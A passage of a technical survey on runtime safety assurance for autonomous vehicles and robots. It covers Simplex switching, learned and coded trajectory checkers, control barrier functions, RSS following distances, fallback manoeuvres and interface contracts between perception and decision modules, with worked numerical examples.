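According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's driverless taxis have a separate onboard validation layer that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. This layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

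The August 2026 post does not explain what the car does after a rejection. It might brake, take another candidate or request a new plan, and each would need a different safety argument. The post also does not give the rate of interventions or of false interventions.

Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but it may depend on the model whose trajectories it checks. An earlier Waymo post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes a large model whose World Decoder generates both trajectories for the vehicle and "signals for trajectory validation". The smaller models on board mirror this structure. If the validation layer relies on those signals, a single error could produce both a dangerous trajectory and the information that makes it look safe. The large model does output explicit objects and road features that a checker can measure, but neither post establishes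 that the layer has separate perception to confirm them.

NVIDIA sells driving software with two stacks, each running from perception to planning. One is conventional and safety-certified. The other is an end-to-end network that runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in images and language and reasons step by step about the road. In a diagram by NVIDIA (2025), the car's controls receive either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan.

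NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the switch in January 2026. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) reported that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to the simpler stack when confidence is low. This resembles Simplex, although a conventional driving stack is far more complex than the fallback controllers Sha had in mind. The trigger also differs, because it depends on confidence rather than on whether the car is about to leave the recoverable set. A network can be confident and wrong, and the check would then leave it in control even as the car left that set.

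Other protections may cover that case. In June 2026, NVIDIA described guardrails made of "deterministic, rule-based functions" alongside an active safety stack with automatic emergency braking, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo. In these descriptions, NVIDIA does not explain how the evaluator measures confidence, whether it is itself a learned model, or which command takes precedence if the evaluator and the emergency brake disagree. The question is less pressing in the first car to use the software, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, because it drives at what NVIDIA calls Level 2++, where a person has to supervise and can overrule both stacks.

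Mobileye is more open about its switching rule and also explains how it tries to make its systems independent. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. The company then combines the two systems in one car. Separate sensors should reduce shared errors, but both systems still meet the same fog and unusual junctions. Mobileye's account of Primary-Guardian-Fallback does not report the most important number, how often the systems fail together, or explain how the guardian decides that a trajectory is valid.

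Outside assessment does not necessarily supply that number. Mobileye (2026) announced that the certification body TÜV SÜD had recommended Mobileye's safety management system for vehicles that drive without a person ready to take over. Such a system covers how a company organises its safety work, so approval of it is useful evidence but does not measure the guardian.

### When the checker is partly learned

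Waymo describes its validation layer as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning, and also says that the layer enforces hard physical limits. This description fits a design in which learned components predict where other cars will go and ordinary code makes the final comparison with each limit. It also fits a design in which a network itself judges whether a trajectory breaks a limit. Engineers can verify the final comparison like ordinary code only in the first design.

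If the code rejects any trajectory that passes within 1 metre of an object on the car's list, engineers can prove that every accepted trajectory stays at least that far from listed objects, however the planner works. But if a network produces the list, the proof does not cover objects that the network misses, such as the unseen wall in the first section.

Whether the proof applies also depends on how the car combines the two checks. If the car moves only when both the code and the learned check accept a trajectory, the learned check can reject more trajectories but cannot waive a limit, so the proof still applies whatever the network does. If the network can overrule the code, perhaps to let the car cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry, the proof no longer covers the car's behaviour.

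Vetoes also have drawbacks. A system that checks ten trajectories a second and wrongly vetoes one in a million would interrupt the car about once every 28 hours of driving. Each interruption is safe only if the fallback can handle the situation at that moment. The coded check can ensure this by accepting only commands that keep the car in the recoverable set.

The argument for a learned checker is that it could catch hazards that rules miss. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane may be clear and the stopping distance ample, so the car would break no physical limit, but a model that interprets images could direct it to turn round. The trawler's net in the earlier table is a similar hazard.

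A learned checker can also have a narrower task than judging the driving, such as flagging inputs that the main network may not handle reliably. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians by Borg and colleagues. Its checker combines a learned detector, which flags camera images unlike the training data, with a rule engine that tests whether the perceived scene is physically plausible.

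Bagnell, however, points out that Aurora wrote many of its rules for rare events, such as traffic coming the wrong way on a motorway, because data-driven AI is weakest there. Even expert drivers may respond badly to events they have never met, so a system trained on recordings of their driving can learn the wrong response, and a checker is most useful in these events.

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, raises a related problem. Many people roll through stop signs, so a network that learns from human driving may treat this as normal. A checker that learned from the same recordings would probably approve the mistake. A learned checker also needs the same impractical number of test hours as the cognitive component if the whole safety claim depends on it.

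Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This is strong evidence for the complete system, but it does not settle the dispute because it does not separate the validation layer's contribution from that of a good planner.

The two sides mostly argue about different hazards. Coded limits should have final authority over hazards that engineers can measure, and a learned check can at most make the system more cautious. For hazards they cannot measure, a learned veto may be the only protection on board, and engineers should claim only the risk reduction they have measured in tests.

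### Matching the arrangement to the machine

The choice depends largely on three questions, which correspond to the first three columns of the table. Can a simple, verified controller bring the machine to a safe state from anywhere it operates? Can engineers define safety in terms of quantities that the machine measures? Can the planner work within a list of allowed actions, or replan in time after a rejection?

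| Safe fallback? | Measurable safety? | Planner accepts constraints? | Arrangement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Shield for a short list of actions, or checker if there is time to replan, with the fallback behind either | Model of the environment, or replanning time |
| Yes | Yes | No | Simplex, or a safety filter if abrupt switching is dangerous and the dynamics are well known | Early interventions, or an optimisation in every cycle |
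| Yes | No | Yes | Symbolic agent with final authority for slow tasks, or a checker with a learned veto | Hand-written rules, and no proof for unmeasured hazards |
| Yes | No | No | Simplex for the measurable hazards, plus a learned veto for the others | More false interventions |
| No | Yes | Yes | Shield, provided that engineers can prove a safe action always remains | Heavy proof effort and a trustworthy model |
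| No | Yes | No | Safety filter with the same proof, or arbitration | Heavy proof effort, or a second driving system |
| No | No | Yes | Arbitration, with limits on speed and route for both planners | Two driving systems and evidence that they rarely fail together |
| No | No | No | None of these: narrow the operational domain, or give authority to a person who has time to act | A less capable machine, or permanent staffing |

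## Setting the intervention condition and the fallback

A decision module has to intervene while the fallback controller can still save the machine, so engineers have to choose the fallback before they can work out when the module should intervene. Suppose a car is travelling at 9 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away. A fallback that brakes at 5 m/s² stops it in 8.1 metres, so the car's state is recoverable. A fallback that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 13.5 metres, so the car hits the wall.

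*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* treats it as a general rule that the existence, size and shape of a safe set all depend on the controller. The viability kernel is the largest set that any controller could keep safe. A fallback that can only brake covers part of the kernel, since some cars that cannot stop in time could still swerve. A more capable fallback covers more of the kernel and lets the module intervene later, but it is harder to verify.

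### The switching rule

Suppose the decision module checks the machine every T seconds, and the fallback's command takes effect τ seconds after the module orders a switch. The module may leave the cognitive component in charge only if every state the machine could reach in the next T + τ seconds is in the recoverable set. The calculation must start from every state that fits the sensor readings and allow for every disturbance in the operational domain, such as a gust or a slope. It can use the command the module has just received, but it must allow for every possible later command that could reach the actuators before the fallback takes over.

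The rule keeps the machine safe by induction, for as long as the assumed limits on delay, error and disturbance hold. Passing one check means that if the machine fails the next, the fallback will take over from a recoverable state. If the machine passes again, the same reasoning applies to the following check.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) formulates the simplest version, which checks only the state predicted one time step ahead. The formula omits delay and sensor error, which can both matter a great deal. In the first section's example, a car moving at 3 m/s fails the two-cycle check when the wall is less than 3.07 metres away. Allowing for errors of 0.25 metres in position and 0.1 m/s in speed raises that distance to 3.45 metres. If the car could also keep accelerating for another 0.2 seconds before the brakes respond,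 the distance becomes 4.69 metres, and the module would reject the command it accepted earlier with the wall 4 metres away.

Kobayashi and colleagues arrived at their two-cycle rule while trying to prove that the car could always stop at its target. They left sensor errors out of the model and suggested covering them with a safety margin.

### Finding a safe set in advance

The quickest check during operation is whether the state lies in a set that engineers have already proved safe under the fallback. They often find this set with a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target state and falls while the fallback is in control, so if V starts below some value c, it stays below c. Engineers choose the largest c for which every state with V below c is within the safety limits.

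Suppose a delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. Let e be its sideways offset in metres and w its sideways speed in metres per second. The fallback applies a sideways acceleration of −(e + w), which pulls the robot back toward the path and damps its motion. The quantity V = e² + w² then changes at a rate of −2w², so it never rises. Any robot that starts with V ≤ 1 therefore stays within 1 metre of its path.

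A robot 0.6 metres off the path and drifting outwards at 0.7 m/s has V = 0.85, which is inside the set. At 0.9 m/s it has V = 1.17, so the module should have intervened earlier. But solving the equations of motion shows that the fallback would have stopped this robot 0.90 metres from the path. The set is valid but smaller than it needs to be, which causes unnecessary interventions.

The proof also assumes that the model is accurate and that the motors can deliver the acceleration (1.5 m/s² in the case above). The set shrinks further if a single function has to work for every load, speed and bend in the path.

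Some designs separate the region where the cognitive component works well from the larger region where the backup is safe. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), the backup starts when the state leaves the inner region and must act before the state leaves the outer one. The method produces several backups with different sampling periods, so the machine can switch between them when computing resources are limited.

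### Safe regions that depend on the context

Jäger and colleagues developed a way to make precomputed sets less cautious, using the path-following robot described in the last section. The context here is how sharply the path bends. They divided the range of possible bends into narrow bins and analysed each bin beforehand.

They began with a small elliptical core around the path, in which the fallback reduces the robot's error whatever the bend. For each bin, they then searched for more states from which the fallback would bring the robot into the core without straying more than 1 metre from the path. During operation, the software estimates which bends the robot will meet while it recovers, and the decision module uses only the states that are safe for all of them. These states form a region at least as large as one that must be safe for every bend in the range, so the module can intervene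 later.

Jäger and colleagues also gave the module two versions of the fallback. The version that drove at 1 m/s was safe from 752 cells of the state space, and the version that drove at 1.5 m/s from 664. They simulated 1,000 runs for each arrangement and reversed the unverified controller's steering for three seconds in every run:

| Fallback available | Mean offset at intervention | Mean time to recover |
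|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 0.41 m | 2.8 s |
| Faster only | 0.39 m | 2.3 s |
| Both | 0.44 m | 2.5 s |

The robot stayed within 1 metre in every run. Having both fallbacks let the module wait slightly longer. The simulations included no comparison with a single fixed region, so they do not measure how much the context contributed.

On a real urban test track, the module guarded a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. The module looked 12 control cycles ahead. In three runs it intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. Three runs is a small sample, and 12 cycles falls between 10, which had been too short for some arrangements on the circular tracks, and 15, which had worked for all of them.

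With this method, safety also depends on how accurately the software estimates the context. The software estimates how sharp a bend is by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. If it uses many points, it can underestimate a sharp bend and accept an unsafe command. If it uses few, noise can trigger false interventions.

### Computing reachable states during operation

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a machine could enter over a given period. When the analysis runs during operation, it needs to cover only the present speed, load and weather, so the resulting set can be less conservative than one computed in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes this analysis as a basis for Simplex switching and cites RusTReach, which combines it with a learned navigation policy and symbolic planning.

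The calculation is valid only if engineers have bounded the disturbances correctly, and it must finish within the control cycle. It also tends to overestimate the set of reachable states, because they usually form a curved shape that the software has to enclose in a simpler one before calculating the next step. For example, a square turned by 45 degrees fits inside an upright square whose sides are 1.41 times as long. After ten such steps, the sides would be 32 times as long. More flexible shapes reduce this growth but take longer to compute. The overestimate is safe, but it makes the module intervene earlier than necessary.

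If the calculation misses its deadline, the module should switch to the fallback. This is safe because the previous check established that the fallback could take over at that moment.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the hazard to give each state a value that shows whether the best control could still avoid the hazard under the worst assumed disturbance. The usual method computes these values on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a machine with four variables needs 100 million points, and one with six needs a trillion. Engineers have therefore traditionally computed the values in advance.

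*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a solver that recomputes the value function on a graphics processor while the robot runs, so the values could reflect a wind or current that changed during the mission. The paper proposes using these values to check each action from a learned controller, and using the slope of the value function to supply a safe override. It leaves to future work both running at 100 times a second with four variables and directly comparing this kind of safety filter with one computed in advance. Without that comparison, there is better evidence for the method's speed than for any gain in safety.

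### Enforcing a barrier function

A control barrier function replaces the set calculation with a formula h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set the condition

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive number called the gain. The value of h can then fall no faster than h(0)e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative. Older conditions did not allow h to fall at all, even far from danger, which would stop a car from approaching anything. Ames and colleagues let it approach, but ever more slowly as the margin shrinks.

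The safety filter from the last section enforces this condition in every control cycle. When the equations of motion are linear in the command, the filter solves a quadratic program, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026).

For the car approaching the wall, h can be the distance that would remain after a full stop, less the half-metre margin: h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b). If the commanded acceleration is u, then ḣ = −v(1 + u/b), and the barrier condition becomes

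u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

When the wall is 3 metres away, the car is moving at 3 m/s and its maximum braking is 3 m/s², h is 1 metre. Suppose the network requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². With a gain of 1 per second, the filter brakes at 2 m/s². With a gain of 3 it holds the speed steady, and with a gain of 5 it allows the requested acceleration. A higher gain interferes less but leaves more of the braking until late, when there is less room to recover from a delay. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the filter requires braking at 3 m/s², the most the car can deliver.

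That last result depends on including the stopping distance in h. With the simpler h = d − 0.5, the commanded acceleration would not appear in ḣ, so the filter could not change ḣ by adjusting it. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address cases where safety and actuator limits conflict and leave the filter with no solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, they calculate in advance where a solution exists for linear systems with linear safety limits.

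The condition also depends on an accurate model. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that the guarantee applies only to a relaxed version of the safe set under disturbances. Engineers should therefore place the boundary of h some way inside the real limit.

A delay between a command and its effect can make the filter fail. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, simulated a car at 20 m/s closing on another at 14 m/s, with a delay of 1.2 seconds. With a filter that ignored the delay, the car broke both the distance limit and the acceleration limit. When the filter predicted the state 1.2 seconds ahead and applied the condition there, the car stayed within both. When the filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car broke the distance limit again, but adding a margin for prediction error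 prevented this. Even with a correct prediction, the car must be safe at the start, because the filter cannot change commands it has already sent.

### How response time sets the following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at Mobileye, gives an explicit formula for how closely one car may follow another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider the worst case that they regard as reasonable. The front car brakes as hard as b_max. The rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at no less than b_min. With rear and front speeds vᵣ and v_f, the minimum safe distance is

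d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed that it has then reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². If the response time is half a second, d = 7.5 + 0.375 + 34.03 − 14.06, or about 27.8 metres. If it is a full second, d = 15 + 1.5 + 40.5 − 14.06, or about 42.9 metres. The extra half-second adds about 15 metres to d, or about 3 metres per tenth of a second, which is twice the distance the car covers in that time at its original speed.

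A slower planner may therefore need a larger gap even if it makes better decisions. The response time in the formula has to cover the whole chain from sensor to brakes, including the decision module's check.

The proof also fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. But if engineers put no limit on its braking, they have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap required with a half-second response time grows from 27.8 to 41.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what drivers may reasonably assume about one another. The fallback must be able to brake at b_min, here 4 m/s², throughout the operational domain.

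Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, applied RSS to a car that can send its path planning to a roadside server. They measured response times by making an object appear in front of a simulated car, 500 times for each arrangement. In 99% of runs, the car responded within 0.319 seconds when it planned on board and 0.450 seconds when it used the server. With the parameters above, those times give distances of 22.7 and 26.4 metres.

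Dehler and colleagues consider the 99% figure sufficient, because the car plans ten times a second and the cycle after a late one will probably be on time. This is a weak basis for a guarantee, because the RSS proof holds only if the response time has an upper limit, and heavy traffic or a congested network could delay several cycles in a row. A safer design would also treat any command that arrives after that limit as a failed check.

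To shorten the handover, the car enters an intermediate state when the gap becomes too small for the server's response time but is still large enough for the onboard planner. In this state, the car starts preparing that planner. This cut the average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds, equivalent to about 1.2 metres of following distance in the example. In eight drives with a real car, the intermediate state avoided seven unnecessary switches to onboard planning and prepared the planner before six others. In four cases, the situation became dangerous too abruptly for any preparation. The real car ran with deliberately lengthened response times, so these drives tested the switching logic but not the timing.

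Delay also affects the cognitive component directly. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a learned driving model completed at least 92% of its routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8%, with collision rates of 83% to 100%. Engineers who test such a model on a fast computer could miss this drop in performance.

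### Giving control back

After an intervention, the module has to decide when to return control to the cognitive component. Kobayashi and colleagues use the same two-cycle test for taking control and for returning it. This keeps their car safe, but it can make control switch rapidly back and forth between the two components.

The car in the wall example fails the test at 3 m/s and 3 metres from the wall, so the fallback brakes. After one cycle of 0.1 seconds, the car is travelling at 2.7 m/s, 2.7 metres from the wall, and passes the test. If the network then accelerates again, the car fails one cycle later. If each switch takes effect immediately, control has switched between the network and the fallback three times in 0.2 seconds.

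For this car, the ride becomes jerky. In other machines, rapid switching can be dangerous even between controllers that are each stable alone. Suppose two controllers both steer a robot back to its path, and one steers four times as strongly as the other for the same offset. If the weaker controller acts whenever the robot is moving away, and the stronger one whenever it is coming back, the robot swings out far and returns fast. Without damping, its speed would double with each crossing of the path. Light damping would slow this growth but not stop it.

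One remedy is hysteresis, making the condition for return stricter than the condition for takeover. In a car, the fallback might take over when the spare stopping distance falls below 1 metre and hand back control only when it rises above 3 metres. Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback stays in control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one to let the machine settle before control returns. However, a fixed period is crude because the machine may settle much sooner or may still not have settled when the period ends.

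Jäger and colleagues therefore return control to the network when the robot's state enters the small core region around the path. They also tested stricter limits inside the core but found no consistent effect on how far the robot strayed. Their argument that the core makes dwell times unnecessary relies on a Lyapunov function that decreases while the fallback is in control. Nobody has shown that it also decreases while the network is in control, so safety after the return still depends on the takeover check.

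Their real robot also had trouble when it switched between its two fallbacks. On the circular tracks, with the module looking 10 cycles ahead, each fallback alone kept the robot within 1 metre in all 86 interventions. When both were available, the robot exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to the module switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Engineers should therefore test the transitions between controllers as well as each controller.

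A fault can persist after the robot's state has recovered. For example, a network whose steering is reversed will steer the robot off the path again as soon as it regains control. The module could count interventions and keep the fallback in control after, say, three in a minute. In the delivery vehicle of Aniculaesei and colleagues, only a safety driver can release the emergency brake. The driver can then drive manually, restore full autonomy or choose a limited mode, in which the vehicle drives more slowly and monitors a smaller zone around itself.

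### Choosing a minimal risk condition

A *minimal risk condition* is the stable state that a system is meant to reach when it cannot continue its task. For a slow warehouse robot, stopping may be enough. For other systems, engineers have to determine how long the machine can stay in the proposed state, what power and sensing it needs to get there, and whether the fault that triggered the fallback could also have disabled that power or sensing.

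Reaching a better end state can require several steps. In the pull-over manoeuvre of Kobayashi and colleagues, the car adjusts its speed to fit a gap, moves into the next lane, moves to the shoulder and stops at a chosen point. Kobayashi and colleagues derive the conditions for each step by working backwards from the stop. A car that considered only its distance from the vehicle ahead could get trapped in its lane. The derivation assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed, so it does not cover a driver who closes the gap.

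A car at a railway crossing needs a different fallback depending on where it is. At 10 m/s, with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², it needs 17.5 metres to stop. The fallback can brake until the car is 17.5 metres from the stop line. Past that point, braking might leave the car on the rails, so the fallback has to drive across and stop on the other side. If the crossing is 10 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, the car has to travel 32.5 metres from that point to clear the crossing. The decision module should let the car pass that point only if no train is due and there is room for the whole car beyond the rails. The fallback must also be able to finish the crossing if the camera fails on the way, perhaps by using a path stored beforehand.

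A vessel in traffic can lose much of its ability to steer when it stops, because a rudder needs water flowing past it. A current of half a metre per second would carry a stopped vessel 30 metres in a minute, so it would reach a shoal 90 metres away in three minutes. A ship following in the same channel may be unable to stop or turn aside. The small vessel in the earlier example could still stop to avoid a crossing vessel, but it would then need a second objective, such as holding its position with thrusters, if it has them, or moving slowly out of the channel to a place where it can anchor. The operational domain should include only waters where at least one of these is possible.

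A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

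The recoverable set for such a manoeuvre depends on height, speed and dive angle. For example, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s loses 283 metres if it takes two seconds to respond and roll level. It loses another 299 metres if it then pulls up along an arc with a net acceleration of 4 g. The system therefore has to act at least 582 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors. The pull-up avoids only the immediate collision. A pilot who wakes can then take over, but an uncrewed aircraft needs a further plan to hold at a safe height and land before its fuel or battery runs out.

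A balancing robot falls when its power is cut, so an ordinary emergency stop can create a hazard. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its feet and it is leaning by 1 degree when the power is cut, it will be leaning by about 30 degrees 1.2 seconds later. A better fallback lowers the robot into a crouch or sitting position before cutting the power. This requires motors, balance sensors and a battery reserve that still work after the fault.

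The robot's recoverable set also depends on how far it can step. In a simple model, a robot of this height that is falling forwards at speed v can stop by placing its foot about 0.3v metres ahead of its centre of mass. If it can reach 0.4 metres, it can recover from a speed of at most 1.3 m/s, and less in practice because a step takes time. If the power supply fails, no controller can prevent the fall, and the only protection is to keep people out of the area where the robot could land.

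## Specifying the interface between the two parts

The decision module calculates from numbers in the messages that other software sends it. Some messages describe the world, such as the distance to a wall, and others contain the command that the cognitive component proposes. In some designs the module also sends constraints back. Even if the module's rule is correct, a misread number can let a car hit the wall, so engineers have to specify these messages as carefully as the rule.

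### What a message must carry

Suppose a neural network sends a car's decision module the message "pedestrian, 12.0". The number could be in metres or feet. It could also be the distance from the camera or from the front bumper, which could be 2 metres further forward. If the module treats a distance from the camera as a distance from the bumper, it could overestimate the car's room to stop by 2 metres.

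The table lists the fields that a usable message needs, with illustrative values.

| Field | Example | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Pedestrian" includes people in wheelchairs and people pushing bicycles | Someone pushing a bicycle fits no category and drops out of the list |
| Units | Metres, metres per second | The module reads 36 km/h as 36 m/s |
| Coordinate frame | Origin at the front bumper, x forwards, y to the left | The module places the pedestrian on the wrong side of the car |
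| Timestamp and expiry | Image taken at 14:03:22.150, valid for 0.3 s | The module uses a position that the pedestrian has left |
| Uncertainty | Within 0.5 m for 99% of detections | The module has no basis for a safety margin |
| Source | Front camera, detector network | The module counts one camera's view twice, as two confirmations |
| Software version | Detector 4.2 | The module applies error limits that engineers measured on an older network |
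| Status | Each part of the view is clear, occupied or unknown | The module treats an empty list as an empty road |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, includes most of these fields. For a detected pedestrian, it also proposes that the message include the evidence for the classification and the conditions in which the detector should be reliable.

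The timestamp has to record when the camera took the image, not when the network finished processing it. If processing takes 0.15 seconds and the network stamps the result at the end, a car travelling at 10 m/s is 1.5 metres closer to the pedestrian than the module calculates. Turning makes the error worse. A car that turns at 20 degrees a second rotates 4 degrees in 0.2 seconds, which shifts the apparent position of an object 30 metres away about 2 metres sideways and can put it in the wrong lane.

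The explicit "unknown" matters because a blinded camera and an empty road can both produce a list with no pedestrians. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component report an unknown or degraded status when data are unavailable, when its uncertainty is too high, or when its observations conflict. This works only for problems the software can detect, so a network that misses a pedestrian in plain view will still report that part of the road as clear.

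### When a field is missing, late or contradictory

The decision module should interpret a defective message in the way that most restricts the cognitive component. If a field is missing, the module should reject the message instead of filling in a default, because a default uncertainty of zero would remove the safety margin. It can keep using the last valid message until that message expires.

A late message is still useful if the module allows for what may have changed. For example, a pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s may have moved up to 0.9 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the reported position could also be off by 0.5 metres, the module should treat everything within 1.4 metres of it as occupied. Once the message expires, the module should treat that part of the view as unknown and plan as if something could be there. If the late message is a proposed command, the module should discard it and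 switch to the fallback controller once the previous command has expired.

The decision module should reject any message that contradicts itself or the known limits of the sensor, such as when a sensor with a range of 80 metres reports an object at 200 metres. If successive messages show a pedestrian jumping 15 metres in a tenth of a second, the detector has probably confused two people, and the module should treat both positions as occupied until later messages resolve the ambiguity. If a camera places an obstacle at 12 metres and lidar places it at 9, the module should plan for 9 rather than average the two to 10.5 metres, where neither sensor detected anything.

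Some quantities have no single cautious value. Suppose one sensor detects a wall ahead, which calls for hard braking, and another detects a lorry close behind, which makes hard braking dangerous. The module then needs a command that is safe in both cases. If none exists, it should have slowed the car earlier, when the two readings first became uncertain.

The system need not stop when it loses a single message from a stream of ten a second. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that responds to rising uncertainty in stages. It first tightens its operating limits, then blocks individual actions and finally switches to the fallback. They caution that an uncertainty estimate does not guarantee safety. The switching rule from the last section therefore applies at every stage, so the module must be able to show that the fallback could recover from every state that fits the old data.

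### Commands, trajectories and plans

The form of the proposed command limits what the module can check. Suppose a delivery van has to pass a parked lorry. The cognitive component could send a steering angle and an acceleration for the next tenth of a second. The module can compare these with the actuators' limits and calculate where the van will be when the command ends. But it cannot determine whether the next command will straighten the wheels, so it has to allow for the worst possible one and may brake during a safe manoeuvre. The advantage of this kind of command is that very little software lies between the check and the motors.

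The cognitive component could instead send a trajectory, such as a list of positions and speeds for the next three seconds. If the van's centre line passes 1.8 metres from the lorry, the van's side clears the lorry by 0.8 metres. Allowing 0.25 metres for error in the van's measured position and 0.2 metres for imperfect steering leaves 0.35 metres. The module can therefore approve a close pass that it might reject if it received only the first steering command.

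This check relies on the controller that turns the trajectory into steering to keep the van within 0.2 metres of the approved path, so engineers must verify that controller too. A trajectory can be clear for three seconds and still end with the van travelling at 10 m/s just short of a wall, so the module should accept a trajectory only if it ends in the recoverable set. The module should also keep checking that the van is following the trajectory.

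A symbolic plan might be "wait for the lorry to leave, then enter bay 4". It contains no positions or speeds, so the module cannot calculate a clearance from it. The module can still check conditions that do not appear in a trajectory, such as whether the van may use bay 4 and whether the plan includes the wait. This check does not cover the software that works out where bay 4 is and how to get there. Zheng and colleagues warn that an error in mapping a symbolic action to physical coordinates can make a formally correct decision wrong in the real world. This translation is even harder when a language model writes the plan.

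Designers could combine these checks by using a rule engine for the plan, a geometric checker for the trajectory, and a Simplex switch for the final command. The switch would catch some errors in the software above it. For example, if the plan is wrong and leads towards a wall, the switch would catch the error even when the trajectory implements the plan correctly.

### Writing the interface as a contract

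An *interface contract* states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Zheng and colleagues propose writing one for each boundary between learned and symbolic software. The assumptions can cover sensor quality, weather, delays and how far conditions differ from the training data. The guarantees can cover the permitted outputs, the size of errors, the response time and consistency over time. Since learned components sometimes err, a contract may give probabilities. Their agenda gives reasons for using contracts, but it reports no experiments and so does not measure the benefit.

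Engineers can derive an error limit statistically. In the simplest version of conformal prediction, they run a detector on 999 images that it did not train on, sort the position errors, and take the 950th smallest as the limit. If new images come from the same conditions as those 999, the next error has at least a 95% chance of staying within the limit. But a detector that sends ten messages a second could still exceed its limit once every two seconds on average.

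Here is a contract for the pedestrian detector of a shuttle that drives in daylight at up to 10 m/s. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Clause | Can the module check it in operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | Light is above 1,000 lux and rain below 4 mm an hour | Yes, with light and rain sensors |
| Assumption 2 | The camera supplies an image every 0.1 s | Yes |
| Assumption 3 | Pedestrians move at no more than 3 m/s | Only for those it detects |
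| Guarantee 1 | Every message contains all eight fields, with distances in metres from the front bumper | Whether the fields are present, but not whether the frame is right |
| Guarantee 2 | The message arrives within 0.15 s of the image and expires 0.3 s after it | Yes, if the clocks agree |
| Guarantee 3 | The reported position is within 0.5 m for 99% of detections | No, this needs testing |
| Guarantee 4 | The detector reports 99.9% of visible pedestrians within 30 m | No, this needs testing |
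| If an assumption fails | The detector reports "unknown" for the whole view, and the module starts a stop | Yes, for assumptions 1 and 2 |

Engineers can now compare the detector's guarantees with the module's assumptions before anyone drives the shuttle. At 10 m/s, with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², the shuttle needs 17.5 metres to stop. It travels another 3 metres if the message is 0.3 seconds old, and the position error adds 0.5 metres. A pedestrian running towards the shuttle at 3 m/s covers 9.9 metres in the 3.3 seconds between the image and the stop. The total is 30.9 metres, but the detector's guarantees extend only to 30 metres. The engineers have to lower the speed limit to about 9.7 m/s or use a detector with a longer range.

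The comparison works because both contracts use numbers for the same quantities. Zheng and colleagues argue that it may also let engineers upgrade the network without verifying the whole system again, provided the new network satisfies the old contract. Engineers would still need new tests for the third and fourth guarantees, since those depend on the network itself.

A message can satisfy every format rule and still mislead. Suppose the network estimates a 70% chance that a pedestrian is standing on the kerb, and the next program records this as the fact "pedestrian on kerb". The units and fields are correct, but the record omits the 30% chance that the pedestrian is in the road. Zheng and colleagues want future interfaces to carry the uncertainty, source and history of each value through every translation. They present this as a research goal because nobody yet has a general method for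 proving that such a translation preserves what matters.

The fourth guarantee is the hardest to use because an undetected pedestrian produces no message for the module to check. As with the unseen wall in the first section, the module needs another source of information about the road.

### Perception Simplex

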